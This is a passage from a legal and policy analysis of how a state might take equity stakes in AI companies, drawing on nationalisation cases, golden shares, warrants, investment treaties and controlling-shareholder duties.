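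Parliament passed an enabling law on 21 February 2008. The Treasury issued *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* the same day and owned the whole bank from midnight. The order transferred the shares, free of any trust or debt secured on them, to the Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer who held them on the Treasury's behalf. Nobody had to sign a transfer form, and the bank's registrar had to record the new owner even without any consent that the bank's own rules required.

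The order also cancelled employees' rights to receive stock, ended the bank's stock exchange listing and let the Treasury appoint and dismiss directors. It stopped lenders from treating the change of owner as a default, a protection that Senator Sanders's bill lacks.

### How the shareholders ended up with nothing

Northern Rock's shares last traded at 90 pence, which valued the bank at about £379 million. An independent valuer decided the compensation, but the legislation required him to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all special support and would provide no more. He also had to assume that the bank could not continue as a going concern and was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. In December 2009 he provisionally concluded that the shares were worth nothing. The Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, later let that valuation stand in *Northern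 Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury*.

Two investment funds, SRM and RAB, together owned almost 20% of the bank. Both had started buying after its troubles became public. They and some of the roughly 150,000 small shareholders challenged the assumptions, arguing that the government expected to get its loans back with penalty interest and then sell the bank at a profit. In their view, someone who saves a perishable asset deserves a reward but not the asset itself.

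The shareholders lost in the High Court's *SRM Global Master Fund* case (2009) and again on appeal. Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners (2009)*, a barristers' summary of the appeal, reports the ruling that the assumptions did not violate the shareholders' property rights. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously agreed in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012). It reasoned that the state had no duty to rescue the bank, so it could refuse to pay for value that only its loans had preserved. Paying the shareholders for that value might also have encouraged other banks to take risks in the hope of a rescue. The judges added that the valuer had still been free to count the bank's assets.

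A *Chicago Journal of International Law* article on the right to property and bank nationalizations objects that the judges deferred completely to the government and ignored the difference between investment funds and people who might depend on their shares to live. The judges did treat the two groups alike, and some small shareholders had lost their life savings. But both groups' shares depended equally on the public loans, so a court would have needed a reason other than market value to pay the small shareholders more.

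*Grainger* would do little to help a government buy a financially healthy AI company cheaply. A valuer who assumed that OpenAI had lost all public support would exclude its federal contracts, but would still be valuing a company that private investors consider worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The European test for fair compensation

The judges in *Grainger* applied the test from *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), a case about Britain's nationalisation of its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. Under *Lithgow*, a state that takes property must normally pay an amount "reasonably related to its value". It may pay less than full market value if it is pursuing economic reform or greater social justice, but it may pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. The Strasbourg court will respect a legislature's choice of terms unless the choice is "manifestly without reasonable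 foundation".

When Britain nationalised shipbuilders, it based the owners' compensation on what their shares would have been worth on the stock exchange in the six months to February 1974, more than three years before it took them. The owners of Hall Russell, a shipbuilder in Aberdeen, received £1.5 million, though they said the company held £3.36 million in cash alone on the day of the transfer. Yarrow, the parent of another shipbuilder, accepted £6 million for a business that its accountants valued at £16 million.

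The owners still lost. The judges accepted the early date because later prices might have reflected the threat of nationalisation. They also noted that the rule applied to companies that had declined as well as those that had grown, so the state bore some losses too.

For a fast-growing company, the valuation date could matter more than anything else in the law. If the gap between valuation and transfer were as long as Britain's, OpenAI shares transferred in December 2026 would be valued as of August 2023. An employee share sale earlier in 2023 valued OpenAI at about $29 billion, so 5% would cost $1.45 billion, compared with $62.5 billion at its current target valuation. Even a deferential court would probably find that the lower price was not reasonably related to the company's value. A valuation date six months before the announcement would be much easier to defend.

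### British Steel in 2026

Britain used this kind of power again in July 2026. The *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* lets a minister transfer either a steel company's shares or its property and debts. The government took British Steel from its Chinese owner, Jingye, the day after the Act became law. On the UK Parliament's list of instruments made under the Act, the title of the main regulations refers to a "property transfer", which suggests that the government took the business and left Jingye with its shares. A state that does this can avoid the old company's unwanted liabilities.

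Jingye had bought British Steel for about £70 million, according to the German broadcaster DW. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), the official record of the parliamentary debate, the minister promised to appoint an independent valuer in the autumn, said that any compensation "could be nil", and noted that the company had been losing money for some time. Jingye replied that it had made the company profitable within a year of buying it, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. That early profit is weak evidence of the company's value, because the company later lost money.

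A British minister can also force an unwelcome owner to sell a company to someone else. The government ordered the investment group LetterOne to sell Upp, a broadband company, because some of LetterOne's ultimate owners were Russian. LetterOne complained that buyers offered less because they knew it had to sell. In 2025 the Court of Appeal refused to order extra compensation, according to Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal clarifies compensation rights under the National Security and Investment* explains that the court distinguished the forced sale from a nationalisation because the government was regulating who could own Upp rather than taking it over.

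### Sweden: shares worth a fifth of profits

Sweden came close to adopting something like an equity tax. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the country's main trade union confederation, proposed that larger companies should issue new shares each year worth 20% of their profits. Union-run funds would own the shares and never sell them. The unions had held down wages at the most profitable companies to keep pay equal across the economy, and Meidner wanted to stop private owners from keeping the resulting gains. The companies would be giving up shares rather than cash, so they would still have the cash to invest.

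The funds' holdings would have grown slowly but without limit. If a company earns a return of r on the value of its shares, it issues new shares equal to 0.2r of the existing total each year. Private owners' fraction of the company after t years is therefore

private fraction = 1 / (1 + 0.2r)<sup>t</sup>

At a 10% return, the company issues 2% more shares a year, and the private fraction falls to half after 35 years. At a 20% return, reaching half takes about 18 years.

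The plan would transfer ownership of a modern technology company much more slowly, because such a company's share price is usually high compared with its profits. A company worth 30 times its yearly profit has a return of only 3.3% by this measure. It would issue 0.67% more shares a year, so the public would own 5% after about eight years and half after about 104 years. A loss-making AI developer would issue no shares under the plan but would still owe Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax.

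The union confederation adopted Meidner's plan in 1976. Employers fought it for years, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. That December, Sweden's parliament passed a version without the compulsory share issues. Companies instead paid a 20% cash tax on inflation-adjusted profits above a threshold, plus a small payroll charge. Five regional funds used the money to buy shares, mostly on the stock market.

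Each fund could hold no more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, which limited the five together to 40%. Shareholders who sold to the funds received the market price, and those who kept their shares were not diluted. The companies still paid the tax. By the early 1990s the funds owned only a few percent of the Swedish stock market. Their tax income ended in 1990, and a centre-right government abolished them after winning the 1991 election and used much of the money to set up research foundations.

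Sweden's experience suggests that opponents may fear gradual public control more than the cost of the tax. The caps formally limited that control but did not save the funds. A fund with few political defenders can be abolished after one election, even if it obtained its shares lawfully.

### The European Union: ordinary shares are safer than golden ones

European Union law lets member states own companies, since Article 345 of the EU's main treaty preserves each country's own rules on property ownership. But Article 63 forbids restrictions on the movement of capital, and the EU's Court of Justice has relied on it to rule against many golden shares, which give a government far more power than an ordinary shareholder with the same investment would have.

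The court reasons that investors from other countries will hesitate to buy into a company if a government can override them. A government can defend its special powers on grounds such as public security, but the powers must go no further than necessary. Raising money or protecting a national champion does not justify them.

A German law of 1960 stopped any Volkswagen shareholder from casting more than 20% of the votes and required more than 80% approval for major decisions. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% of the company, so it could block those decisions. The law also guaranteed Lower Saxony and the federal government seats on the supervisory board. The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2007. Germany then repealed the guaranteed seats and the voting cap, which let larger shareholders use all their votes. It kept the 80% rule, and the court allowed this in 2013.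 Lower Saxony kept its shares throughout.

Belgium won a similar case in 2002 because its powers were narrower. Its energy minister could object to the sale of important gas pipelines, but only within a fixed period and only to protect the country's energy supply. The company could challenge the objection in court.

If France wanted 5% of the AI developer Mistral, it could buy ordinary shares on the same terms as anyone else. A general veto over Mistral's investors or strategy would probably be unlawful. France could more easily defend a power to stop the company from moving a militarily important model abroad, provided the law set a deadline and let a judge review the decision. Paying too much for the shares could also raise a problem under EU state aid rules. The European Commission accepted Britain's purchase of Northern Rock shares on the condition that the price excluded the value of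 state support.

### China: 1% and a director

Chinese officials have gained influence over technology companies through much smaller stakes, which Chinese policy documents call "special management shares". Officials first experimented with these shares as a way to influence media companies, then extended them to internet companies from the mid-2010s.

In 2021 a company controlled by state bodies, including a fund linked to China's internet regulator, bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. The state-controlled company paid about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000) and gained the right to choose one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary held important licences for ByteDance's Chinese apps. In 2020 a similar investor paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. Weibo told its investors that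 the state's director could veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

Formally, the state acquired these stakes by agreement. The subsidiary issued new shares, the state investor paid for them, and the existing owners accepted a small dilution. No public record shows that officials threatened ByteDance or Weibo. However, both companies needed licences from the same government, and TikTok has said that ByteDance's arrangement was necessary for a Chinese news licence. An American court might ask whether granting a permit in exchange for such a stake was an illegal exaction, but a Chinese company has little chance of winning that argument in a Chinese court.

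Foreign investors lost very little money directly. They mostly own shares in a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands, which receives the Chinese business's profits through contracts with subsidiaries such as these. The state's 1% of a subsidiary therefore did not give it 1% of ByteDance's profits. The stake was valuable because it came with a director and vetoes. An American government that wanted to share AI's profits with citizens would need a larger economic stake with fewer powers.

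### Whose law governs the shares

A government can use compulsory methods only on shares within its jurisdiction. Delaware law treats stock in a Delaware company as located in Delaware, wherever its owner lives. If Britain passed a law transferring 5% of OpenAI to its Treasury, an American court would almost certainly refuse to recognise the transfer. Britain could take shares in OpenAI's British subsidiary, but OpenAI could move the subsidiary's staff and contracts elsewhere.

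Google DeepMind is more exposed because its main company is British. Parliament could transfer that company's shares from Alphabet to the state, as it did with Northern Rock's shares, but the most valuable models and computers might belong to other parts of Alphabet.

A country with a large market could instead ask for shares as part of a deal over licences, as China did. If ten countries each ended up with 5% of an AI company through newly issued shares, its existing owners would be left with half. A company that voluntarily gave shares to the US government would find it harder to justify refusing other countries.

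### Foreign investors and their treaties

A foreign investor may have rights that local shareholders lack. Jingye began consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China in June 2026, Argus Media reported. In a statement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, the company said Britain had refused reasonable compensation because it thought British Steel had "no value". The 1986 treaty lets investors take to arbitration only disputes over how much a government owes for property it has taken, which is what Jingye and Britain disagree about. In late August Jingye was still demanding full payment (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

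Modern American investment treaties generally require prompt payment of fair market value for expropriated property, disregarding any fall in price caused by news of the taking. This is stricter than the standard in *Lithgow*. But most of the biggest foreign investors in American AI companies come from countries that have no modern investment treaty with the United States.

| Foreign investor | American AI investment | Protection by treaty with the United States |
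|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | 1953 friendship treaty; Japan can sue, but SoftBank cannot |
| GIC and Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | 2004 trade agreement; investors can seek arbitration |
| MGX (United Arab Emirates) | OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (through xAI) | No investment treaty |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and SpaceX (through xAI) | No investment treaty |
| Oman Investment Authority | SpaceX (through xAI) | 2009 trade agreement; investors can seek arbitration |

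SoftBank matters most for OpenAI, where it owned about 11% at the end of 2025 and has since agreed to invest more. The 1953 treaty with Japan requires the United States to pay "just compensation" for Japanese property that it takes. If the United States did not pay, SoftBank would have to persuade the Japanese government to bring a case at the International Court of Justice. Japan might decide that its security alliance with the United States mattered more.

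GIC and Temasek are better placed because they can start a case themselves. The United States might object that GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, is part of a government and not an ordinary investor. That objection would be difficult to make because the trade agreement defines investors to include the two governments as well as their companies.

An equity tax would lead to a harder dispute. Under the Singapore agreement, an investor who claims a tax is an expropriation must first put the question to both countries' tax authorities. If the authorities agree within six months that it is not an expropriation, the claim fails. Singapore's officials could let GIC's claim proceed by refusing to agree. Suppose a Singaporean fund held $10 billion of Anthropic stock when Congress imposed a 50% tax. If Singapore's officials refused to agree, the fund could ask arbitrators for the $5 billion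 it had lost, even if American courts had upheld the tax.

The United States would probably reply that the loss from issuing new shares belongs to the company, as Delaware law and *Starr* suggest. It has made a similar argument in earlier treaty cases. Some arbitrators have let shareholders recover for harm to their company under other countries' treaties, so the outcome is uncertain. An order to hand over existing shares would not raise that question, because the state would be taking the investor's own property.

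An unprotected investor could try to move its shares to a company in Singapore, but it would need to do so early. In 2015, arbitrators refused to hear Philip Morris's claim against Australia because the tobacco company had reorganised to gain treaty protection once it could foresee the dispute. An investor that moved its AI shares now, with Sanders's bill already before Congress, would face the same objection.

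### When a foreign state wants the shares

The United States can block a foreign government from acquiring shares in American AI companies, even if the company agrees. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Its review of a Japanese takeover of US Steel led to the US government's golden share in that company.

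A gift of shares to a foreign state is still subject to this review, which depends on the rights the state receives, not the price. The committee can review any transaction that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some smaller investments in companies that make sensitive technology or hold sensitive personal data about Americans, if the investor gets a board seat, access to secret technical information or a say in important decisions. OpenAI is probably one of these companies because people give ChatGPT health information, whether or not the committee decides that its models are sensitive technology.

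If Norway received 5% of OpenAI with ordinary votes and no special rights, the committee would probably have no power over the transfer, but it could review the transfer if Norway also received a board seat. A foreign government's fund generally has to notify the committee at least 30 days before it acquires 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive company. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from the notice requirement and from review of investments that don't give them control.

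A full review normally takes up to 90 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The president can forbid the transfer or order the foreign state to sell shares it has already received. Courts cannot review the president's security judgment, although a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company must be able to see and respond to the unclassified evidence. Foreign governments that want a share of American AI profits would therefore do best to accept a small stake without a board seat, which would give them little influence over the companies.

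## What rights and duties would the state have as a shareholder?

Giving the state "5% of OpenAI" could mean giving it votes, vetoes, a share of profits, or some mix of these. The choice affects which approvals the company needs, how easily a later administration could undo the deal, and whether the state would owe any duties to the other stockholders.

### Ordinary and non-voting shares

Voting common stock would give the state dividends, part of the price if the company is sold, and a vote on directors and mergers. But a small holder's votes would decide little at the leading AI developers. OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director, and Anthropic's founders cast 50.1% of the general votes. The government has also agreed to restrict its votes before, and must usually vote its Intel shares as Intel's board recommends.

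Non-voting stock can give the state the same financial return as voting stock, and directors owe its holders the same fiduciary duties. To issue it, the company still needs enough authorised shares, its investors' consent and an exemption from securities registration. But because the new shares don't change who controls the company, they are less likely to trigger lenders' change-of-control clauses or the stock exchanges' rules on voting rights.

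An agency with the power to sell could sell either kind of stock. It would have more trouble giving the shares back for nothing, because the Constitution lets Congress decide how to dispose of federal property, but few people would have standing to challenge a giveaway in court.

### The US Steel golden share

The main American example of a golden share came from a foreign takeover. In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in a deal worth $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement.

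US Steel issued the US government a golden share, and Nippon promised about $11 billion of new investment by 2028, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). The government cannot transfer the share, which pays no dividends and carries no general vote, but it can appoint and remove one director. US Steel also needs the government's consent before it cuts the promised investment, changes its name or headquarters, reincorporates abroad, moves production or jobs out of the country, or makes a material acquisition of an American competitor. The government can also block some plant closures and some decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

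US Steel's charter names Trump personally. The written consent it requires must come from him or someone he designates while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. When Spotlight PA (2025) asked why, the White House replied that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", which the charter's wording does not support.

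In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, published in November 2025, Trump declared that he held the share. He designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, to exercise the vetoes. The director he appointed is David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer who had warned Intel that rejecting the government's terms would have consequences. Friedman and colleagues describe the position as one for an "independent" director, but Shapiro is independent of Nippon and not of the US government.

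Federal ethics law makes it hard for the government to put its own officials on a company's board. An official who sits on a company's board generally commits a crime if he works on a government matter that affects the company's finances. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this rule normally prevents officials from serving on outside boards as part of their jobs, unless a statute or a waiver allows it. A Commerce official on OpenAI's board would need such a statute or waiver before working on rules for OpenAI's models.

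The vetoes may already have had an effect. Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, credit the administration with forcing US Steel to reopen a unionised plant in Granite City, Illinois (2026, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*). US Steel attributed the restart of a blast furnace there to customer demand, so the golden share may not have been the only cause. Unions also have some reason to be wary of the vetoes. A lawyer who represents employers told Bloomberg Government that managers might be unable to make unions a binding offer if the government could veto it (*Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*).

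An AI company could issue a golden share without noticeably diluting other shareholders, which avoids most of the problems with pre-emptive rights, anti-dilution clauses and the 20% rule. The company's charter would have to create the share's powers, so stockholders might still need to vote. The state could then veto, for example, a plan to move a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another country. A later president could not sell a share like US Steel's, but could make it ineffective by approving whatever the company asked to do.

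### Warrants

Suppose OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion and gives the state a warrant to buy new shares later at today's price, equal to 5% of the enlarged company. If OpenAI's value doubles, the state can pay $65.8 billion for shares worth $128.3 billion, a gain of $62.5 billion. If the value falls, the state lets the warrant expire and loses nothing. Many warrants allow the holder to take fewer shares, worth the gain, without paying, in which case Congress would not have to appropriate the $65.8 billion.

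Directors would find a warrant easier to defend than a gift of shares, because existing holders would give up only part of any future growth. But the directors would still be giving away something valuable. The company must set aside authorised shares for the warrant, and investors' pre-emptive rights usually cover warrants.

The government took warrants on airline stock in return for pandemic aid in 2020 and 2021, as Harrell recounts, and the Treasury auctioned them in 2024 for about $550 million. An administration that didn't want to keep a warrant could auction it too, or let it expire.

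### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise money to the public without issuing stock. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a commitment by an AI developer to give away a large part of any profits on a scale no company has ever earned, such as more than 1% of the world's economic output. A company that signs early gives up little in expected value, since it will probably never earn that much. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that Delaware directors could lawfully agree to the clause.

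An invented schedule shows how such a clause might work. The company pays 1% of any profits that fall between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any that fall between 1% and 10%. If world output is $120 trillion, a company that earns $2 trillion in a year owes $10.8 billion on the first band and $160 billion on the second, which is about 8.5% of its profits in total. A company that earns $100 billion owes nothing, because the first band starts at $120 billion.

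No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. It dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring, before they had produced any payment. The nonprofit instead received its ordinary stake and a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. A government relying on a contract runs a similar risk that the company will later want to renegotiate it.

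A contract that entitles the government to a share of a company's profits avoids nearly all the company-law rules on issuing shares. It may still fall under securities law, because the Securities Act's definition of a security includes a "participation in any profit-sharing agreement", but the private-placement exemption should cover a contract with the Treasury. The greater weakness is that the company's spending decisions affect how much it owes. If the company reinvests everything it earns, the government may receive nothing under the contract for decades, whereas a stockholder would still own something valuable.

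*Brief #12* from the Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on sharing the gains from AI, points out that the profits from AI might go to the labs' suppliers, or to the businesses that use AI, instead of to the labs. This would also be a problem for a state that held shares in the labs, because it would need a much broader portfolio to get a share of the gains.

| Interest | What the public gets | What the company avoids | How a later administration could end it |
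|---|---|---|---|
| Voting common stock | Profits and votes | Very little | Sell it |
| Non-voting stock | Profits | Most problems over control | Sell it |
| Golden share | Vetoes, and perhaps a director | Problems caused by dilution | Approve every request, or agree to cancel it |
| Warrant | A gain if the share price rises | Immediate dilution | Sell it or let it expire |
| Profit contract | Cash if profits are large | Nearly all rules on issuing shares | Renegotiate it |

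Congress could make any of these harder to undo by passing a law that forbids a sale or cancellation without its approval.

### When a large holder owes duties to the others

An ordinary stockholder may vote in its own interest, but a controlling stockholder owes the others a fiduciary duty not to use its control to enrich itself at their expense.

Under the traditional Delaware test, a holder was a controller if it had most of the votes or actually controlled the company's decisions (Kahan and Rock, 2010, *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*). The 2025 amendments to Delaware law made the test stricter. A holder now counts as a controller if it has a majority of the votes for directors or the right to choose a majority of the board. It also counts if it has at least a third of the votes and as much power over management as a majority owner would have.

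An ordinary 5% holder therefore owes no such duties. The holder of a golden share like US Steel's owes none either, even if it uses the share to keep a plant open at the other owners' expense. A public fund with exactly half the votes would not meet the majority test, but it could still be a controller if it dominated the company's management.

When the Treasury owned 60% of General Motors, the law professors Kahan and Rock imagined the Treasury pressing a lender it controlled to offer cheap loans to the customers of a carmaker it also controlled. If a private owner did this, the lender's other stockholders could sue. The owner would have to show that the deal was fair, unless independent directors or disinterested stockholders had properly approved it.

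A court might find the state's motives less familiar than a private owner's. Suppose the state owned half of an AI developer and 9.9% of Intel, and made the developer overpay Intel by $1 billion for chips. The state would lose $500 million through the developer and gain only $99 million through Intel. A president might accept that loss to save Intel's factories, but an investor seeking profit would not.

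### *Starr* and the New York Fed

The main case on whether these duties bind a federal body arose from AIG's rescue in 2008. Starr International, an AIG stockholder, sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, arguing that the bank had controlled AIG and breached its duties to AIG's other stockholders. Starr also sued the United States separately over the government's 79.9% stake.

Starr had two main complaints. The first was that a fund set up by the New York Fed had bought $62 billion of assets from AIG's trading partners at face value, although Starr believed many of them would have accepted less. The second was about how the government got its common stock. AIG had issued preferred stock to a trust for the Treasury's benefit, but did not have enough authorised common shares for the trust to convert it. In June 2009 the common stockholders voted against authorising more.

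AIG then used a reverse split, which combines existing shares into fewer, larger ones. Suppose a company has 5 billion authorised shares and 3 billion outstanding. A 20-for-1 reverse split leaves 150 million outstanding, so the company can issue 4.85 billion more without raising the authorised total. The trust could vote on the split and had enough votes to approve it.

According to SDNY Blog, the trial judge dismissed the case because Starr had not shown that the New York Fed had enough control over AIG, and because federal law displaced Delaware's rules in any case. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed on the second ground alone in *Starr International Co., Inc. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2014). It reasoned that a controller under Delaware law must serve the company's stockholders, while the New York Fed had to act for the whole economy in an emergency. The court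 did not decide whether the rescue had exceeded the New York Fed's powers. The Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal that June, Carrier Management (2014) reported.

Morris (2014), in *When a Bailout Is a Taking*, concluded from the AIG rescue that the usual fiduciary duties appear not to apply when the United States takes control of a company. But the Second Circuit based its ruling on the financial crisis and the statutes that governed the New York Fed. It contrasted the rescue with *United States v. Kimbell Foods* (1979), in which the Supreme Court had applied state law to ordinary federal loans. A long-term stake in a healthy AI company looks more like those loans. The ruling also does not bind federal courts in Delaware, which belong to a different circuit.

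### Suing the state or the directors

Even if Delaware's shareholder duties applied to the United States, sovereign immunity would make them hard to enforce. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and Kahan and Rock identify three laws in which Congress has broadly consented to suits.

The Federal Tort Claims Act allows damages for many wrongful acts, but not for officials' policy choices, and a court might not treat a breach of fiduciary duty as a tort. Kahan and Rock thought a damages claim under this act so uncertain that no rational lawyer would take it for a share of the winnings. The Tucker Act covers money claims based on a contract, a federal law or the Constitution, so a stockholder would have to find a right to payment in one of those. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court block unlawful agency action but not award damages.

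Stockholders could sue the company's directors instead, because directors owe duties to all stockholders, whoever elected them. The directors might reply that pleasing a powerful regulator was good for the company. Delaware courts have not settled whether that defence works when the regulator is also the controlling stockholder. Elson and Goossen (2016) warn in *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom* that such an owner puts independent directors in a difficult position, because its aims may conflict with raising the value of the shares.

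Much of the political pressure would never reach the board. In 2009 General Motors planned to close a distribution centre in Norton, Massachusetts, but kept it open after Congressman Barney Frank called the company's chief executive. A stockholder could sue an executive who gave in to such a call, but would first have to learn about it.

In 2010, Kahan and Rock advised Delaware's judges to avoid lawsuits over the government's conduct as a controlling shareholder. A court rule lets a judge dismiss a lawsuit if an essential party cannot be brought into it, and a state court generally cannot compel the United States to appear. In *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock (2011) concluded that neither legal structures set up in advance nor later court review offered much protection against political interference. The remaining options were to invent new forms of accountability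 or to sell the shares quickly. A permanent AI fund would rule out a quick sale, but Congress could improve accountability by allowing other stockholders to sue the fund on the same terms as a private controller.

### Owning part of every competitor

OpenAI's executives suggested that other leading AI firms also give 5%, which would make the state an owner of several rivals. Such an owner gains little when one company takes customers from another. If OpenAI cut its prices, earned an extra $600 million and cost Anthropic $1 billion in profit, a state with 5% of each would lose $20 million. In 2018 three economists reported that shared ownership by large investment funds had raised American airfares by 3% to 7%. Other researchers later re-examined the airline data and found no such effect, so it is uncertain how much shared ownership raises prices.

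Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies above a modest size. The antitrust agencies also object when an investor sends different representatives to two rivals' boards. Usually someone resigns to fix the problem. A state that wanted directors at both OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble complying unless Congress made an exception.

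The federal government itself is probably not subject to antitrust law. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a company that made mail sacks accused the Postal Service of trying to create a monopoly. The Supreme Court unanimously held that antitrust law did not apply, because the Postal Service is part of the United States and the United States is not a "person" under those laws. The same reasoning would protect a Treasury fund, but it is less clear whether it would protect an individual whom the fund placed on the boards of two companies.

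The companies would not share the Treasury's protection from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because only Congress could grant immunity. If a Treasury official urged OpenAI and Anthropic to stop undercutting each other and they agreed to do so, both companies could be liable.

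### Can the state regulate companies it owns?

The government had stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. Critics on the left and right worry that ownership will weaken oversight. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, that a state with AI shares would have reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. They share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims, but would instead tax data centres' energy use and have public institutions build their own AI models.

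DeHaven, the Cato analyst, similarly doubts that the government could stay neutral as an owner, because it already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them (Leddy). R Street adds that the Sanders commission would have to restrain companies' risk-taking while depending on the same companies for the dividends it had promised voters. American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's board seats to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out. The Windfall Trust worries about that too, and about the state favouring OpenAI if it owns shares in that company but not in its rivals.

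These critics are right about the incentive, but its strength depends on the size of the stake. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a state with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion and a state with 50% would lose $50 billion. The federal government already benefits through the corporate income tax when AI companies do well. A 5% stake would add to this existing conflict of interest, and a 50% stake would make it much worse.

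Both sides cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Schneier and Nathan Sanders say that the fund's oil holdings have not made oil companies greener, and that dependence on those holdings has held back the government's climate policy. Wilkins and Tucker reply that the government has told the fund to press more than 7,000 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. The fund is a poor guide to the American proposals because it invests abroad, mostly in companies that Norway does not regulate. Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, is a closer comparison. The state directly owns 67% of it, and the industry ministry manages those shares while the energy ministry oversees oil policy.

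The United States could likewise bar the agencies that regulate AI from managing the shares. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, the president could probably dismiss both the heads of those agencies and the people who manage the shares.

### The case for votes, and for doing without them

Supporters want the state to have influence that regulation cannot provide. Wilkins and Tucker point out that voters do not elect OpenAI's board or decide whether Anthropic's or Google's models should prioritize engagement over accuracy. A public director could object before the company acted. Officials can also sign a share deal much faster than they can write a rule or win a lawsuit. But that speed leaves less room for public input, and Wilkins and Tucker complain that the public had almost no say in the Trump administration's deals. They want Congress to supervise how the government votes its shares,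 and they acknowledge that a bad administration could use those votes to enrich the president's family.

Wu asks separately which kinds of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. Few do both well. Non-voting shares, warrants and profit contracts can raise money but provide almost no oversight, while a golden share can provide oversight but raises almost no money. Voting shares can in principle do both, but only if the state has enough votes to affect the result.

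Bearer-Friend and Polcz object to non-voting stakes because such stakes give the public money "in place of any democratic say". The public would share the risk that an AI company fails, but could not replace the directors who caused the failure. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also fear that an administration could quietly unwind a non-voting stake. That risk is almost as great for voting shares, because an agency could sell either kind unless a statute prevented it.

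A defender of non-voting stock can reply that 5% of the votes would not let the state replace anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic. The public would lose little by giving up those votes, and a president would find it harder to interfere in the companies for political reasons. Congress could still regulate the companies directly, with rules that also applied to developers in which the state owned no shares.

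That reply is convincing for a 5% stake but much weaker for a 50% stake, because a state with half the votes could often choose the directors. The state could also combine non-voting shares with a golden share that lets it veto only a few security decisions, such as moving model weights abroad. A court or another outside body would then need to decide disputes over the veto, because officials could otherwise use it to demand unrelated favours.
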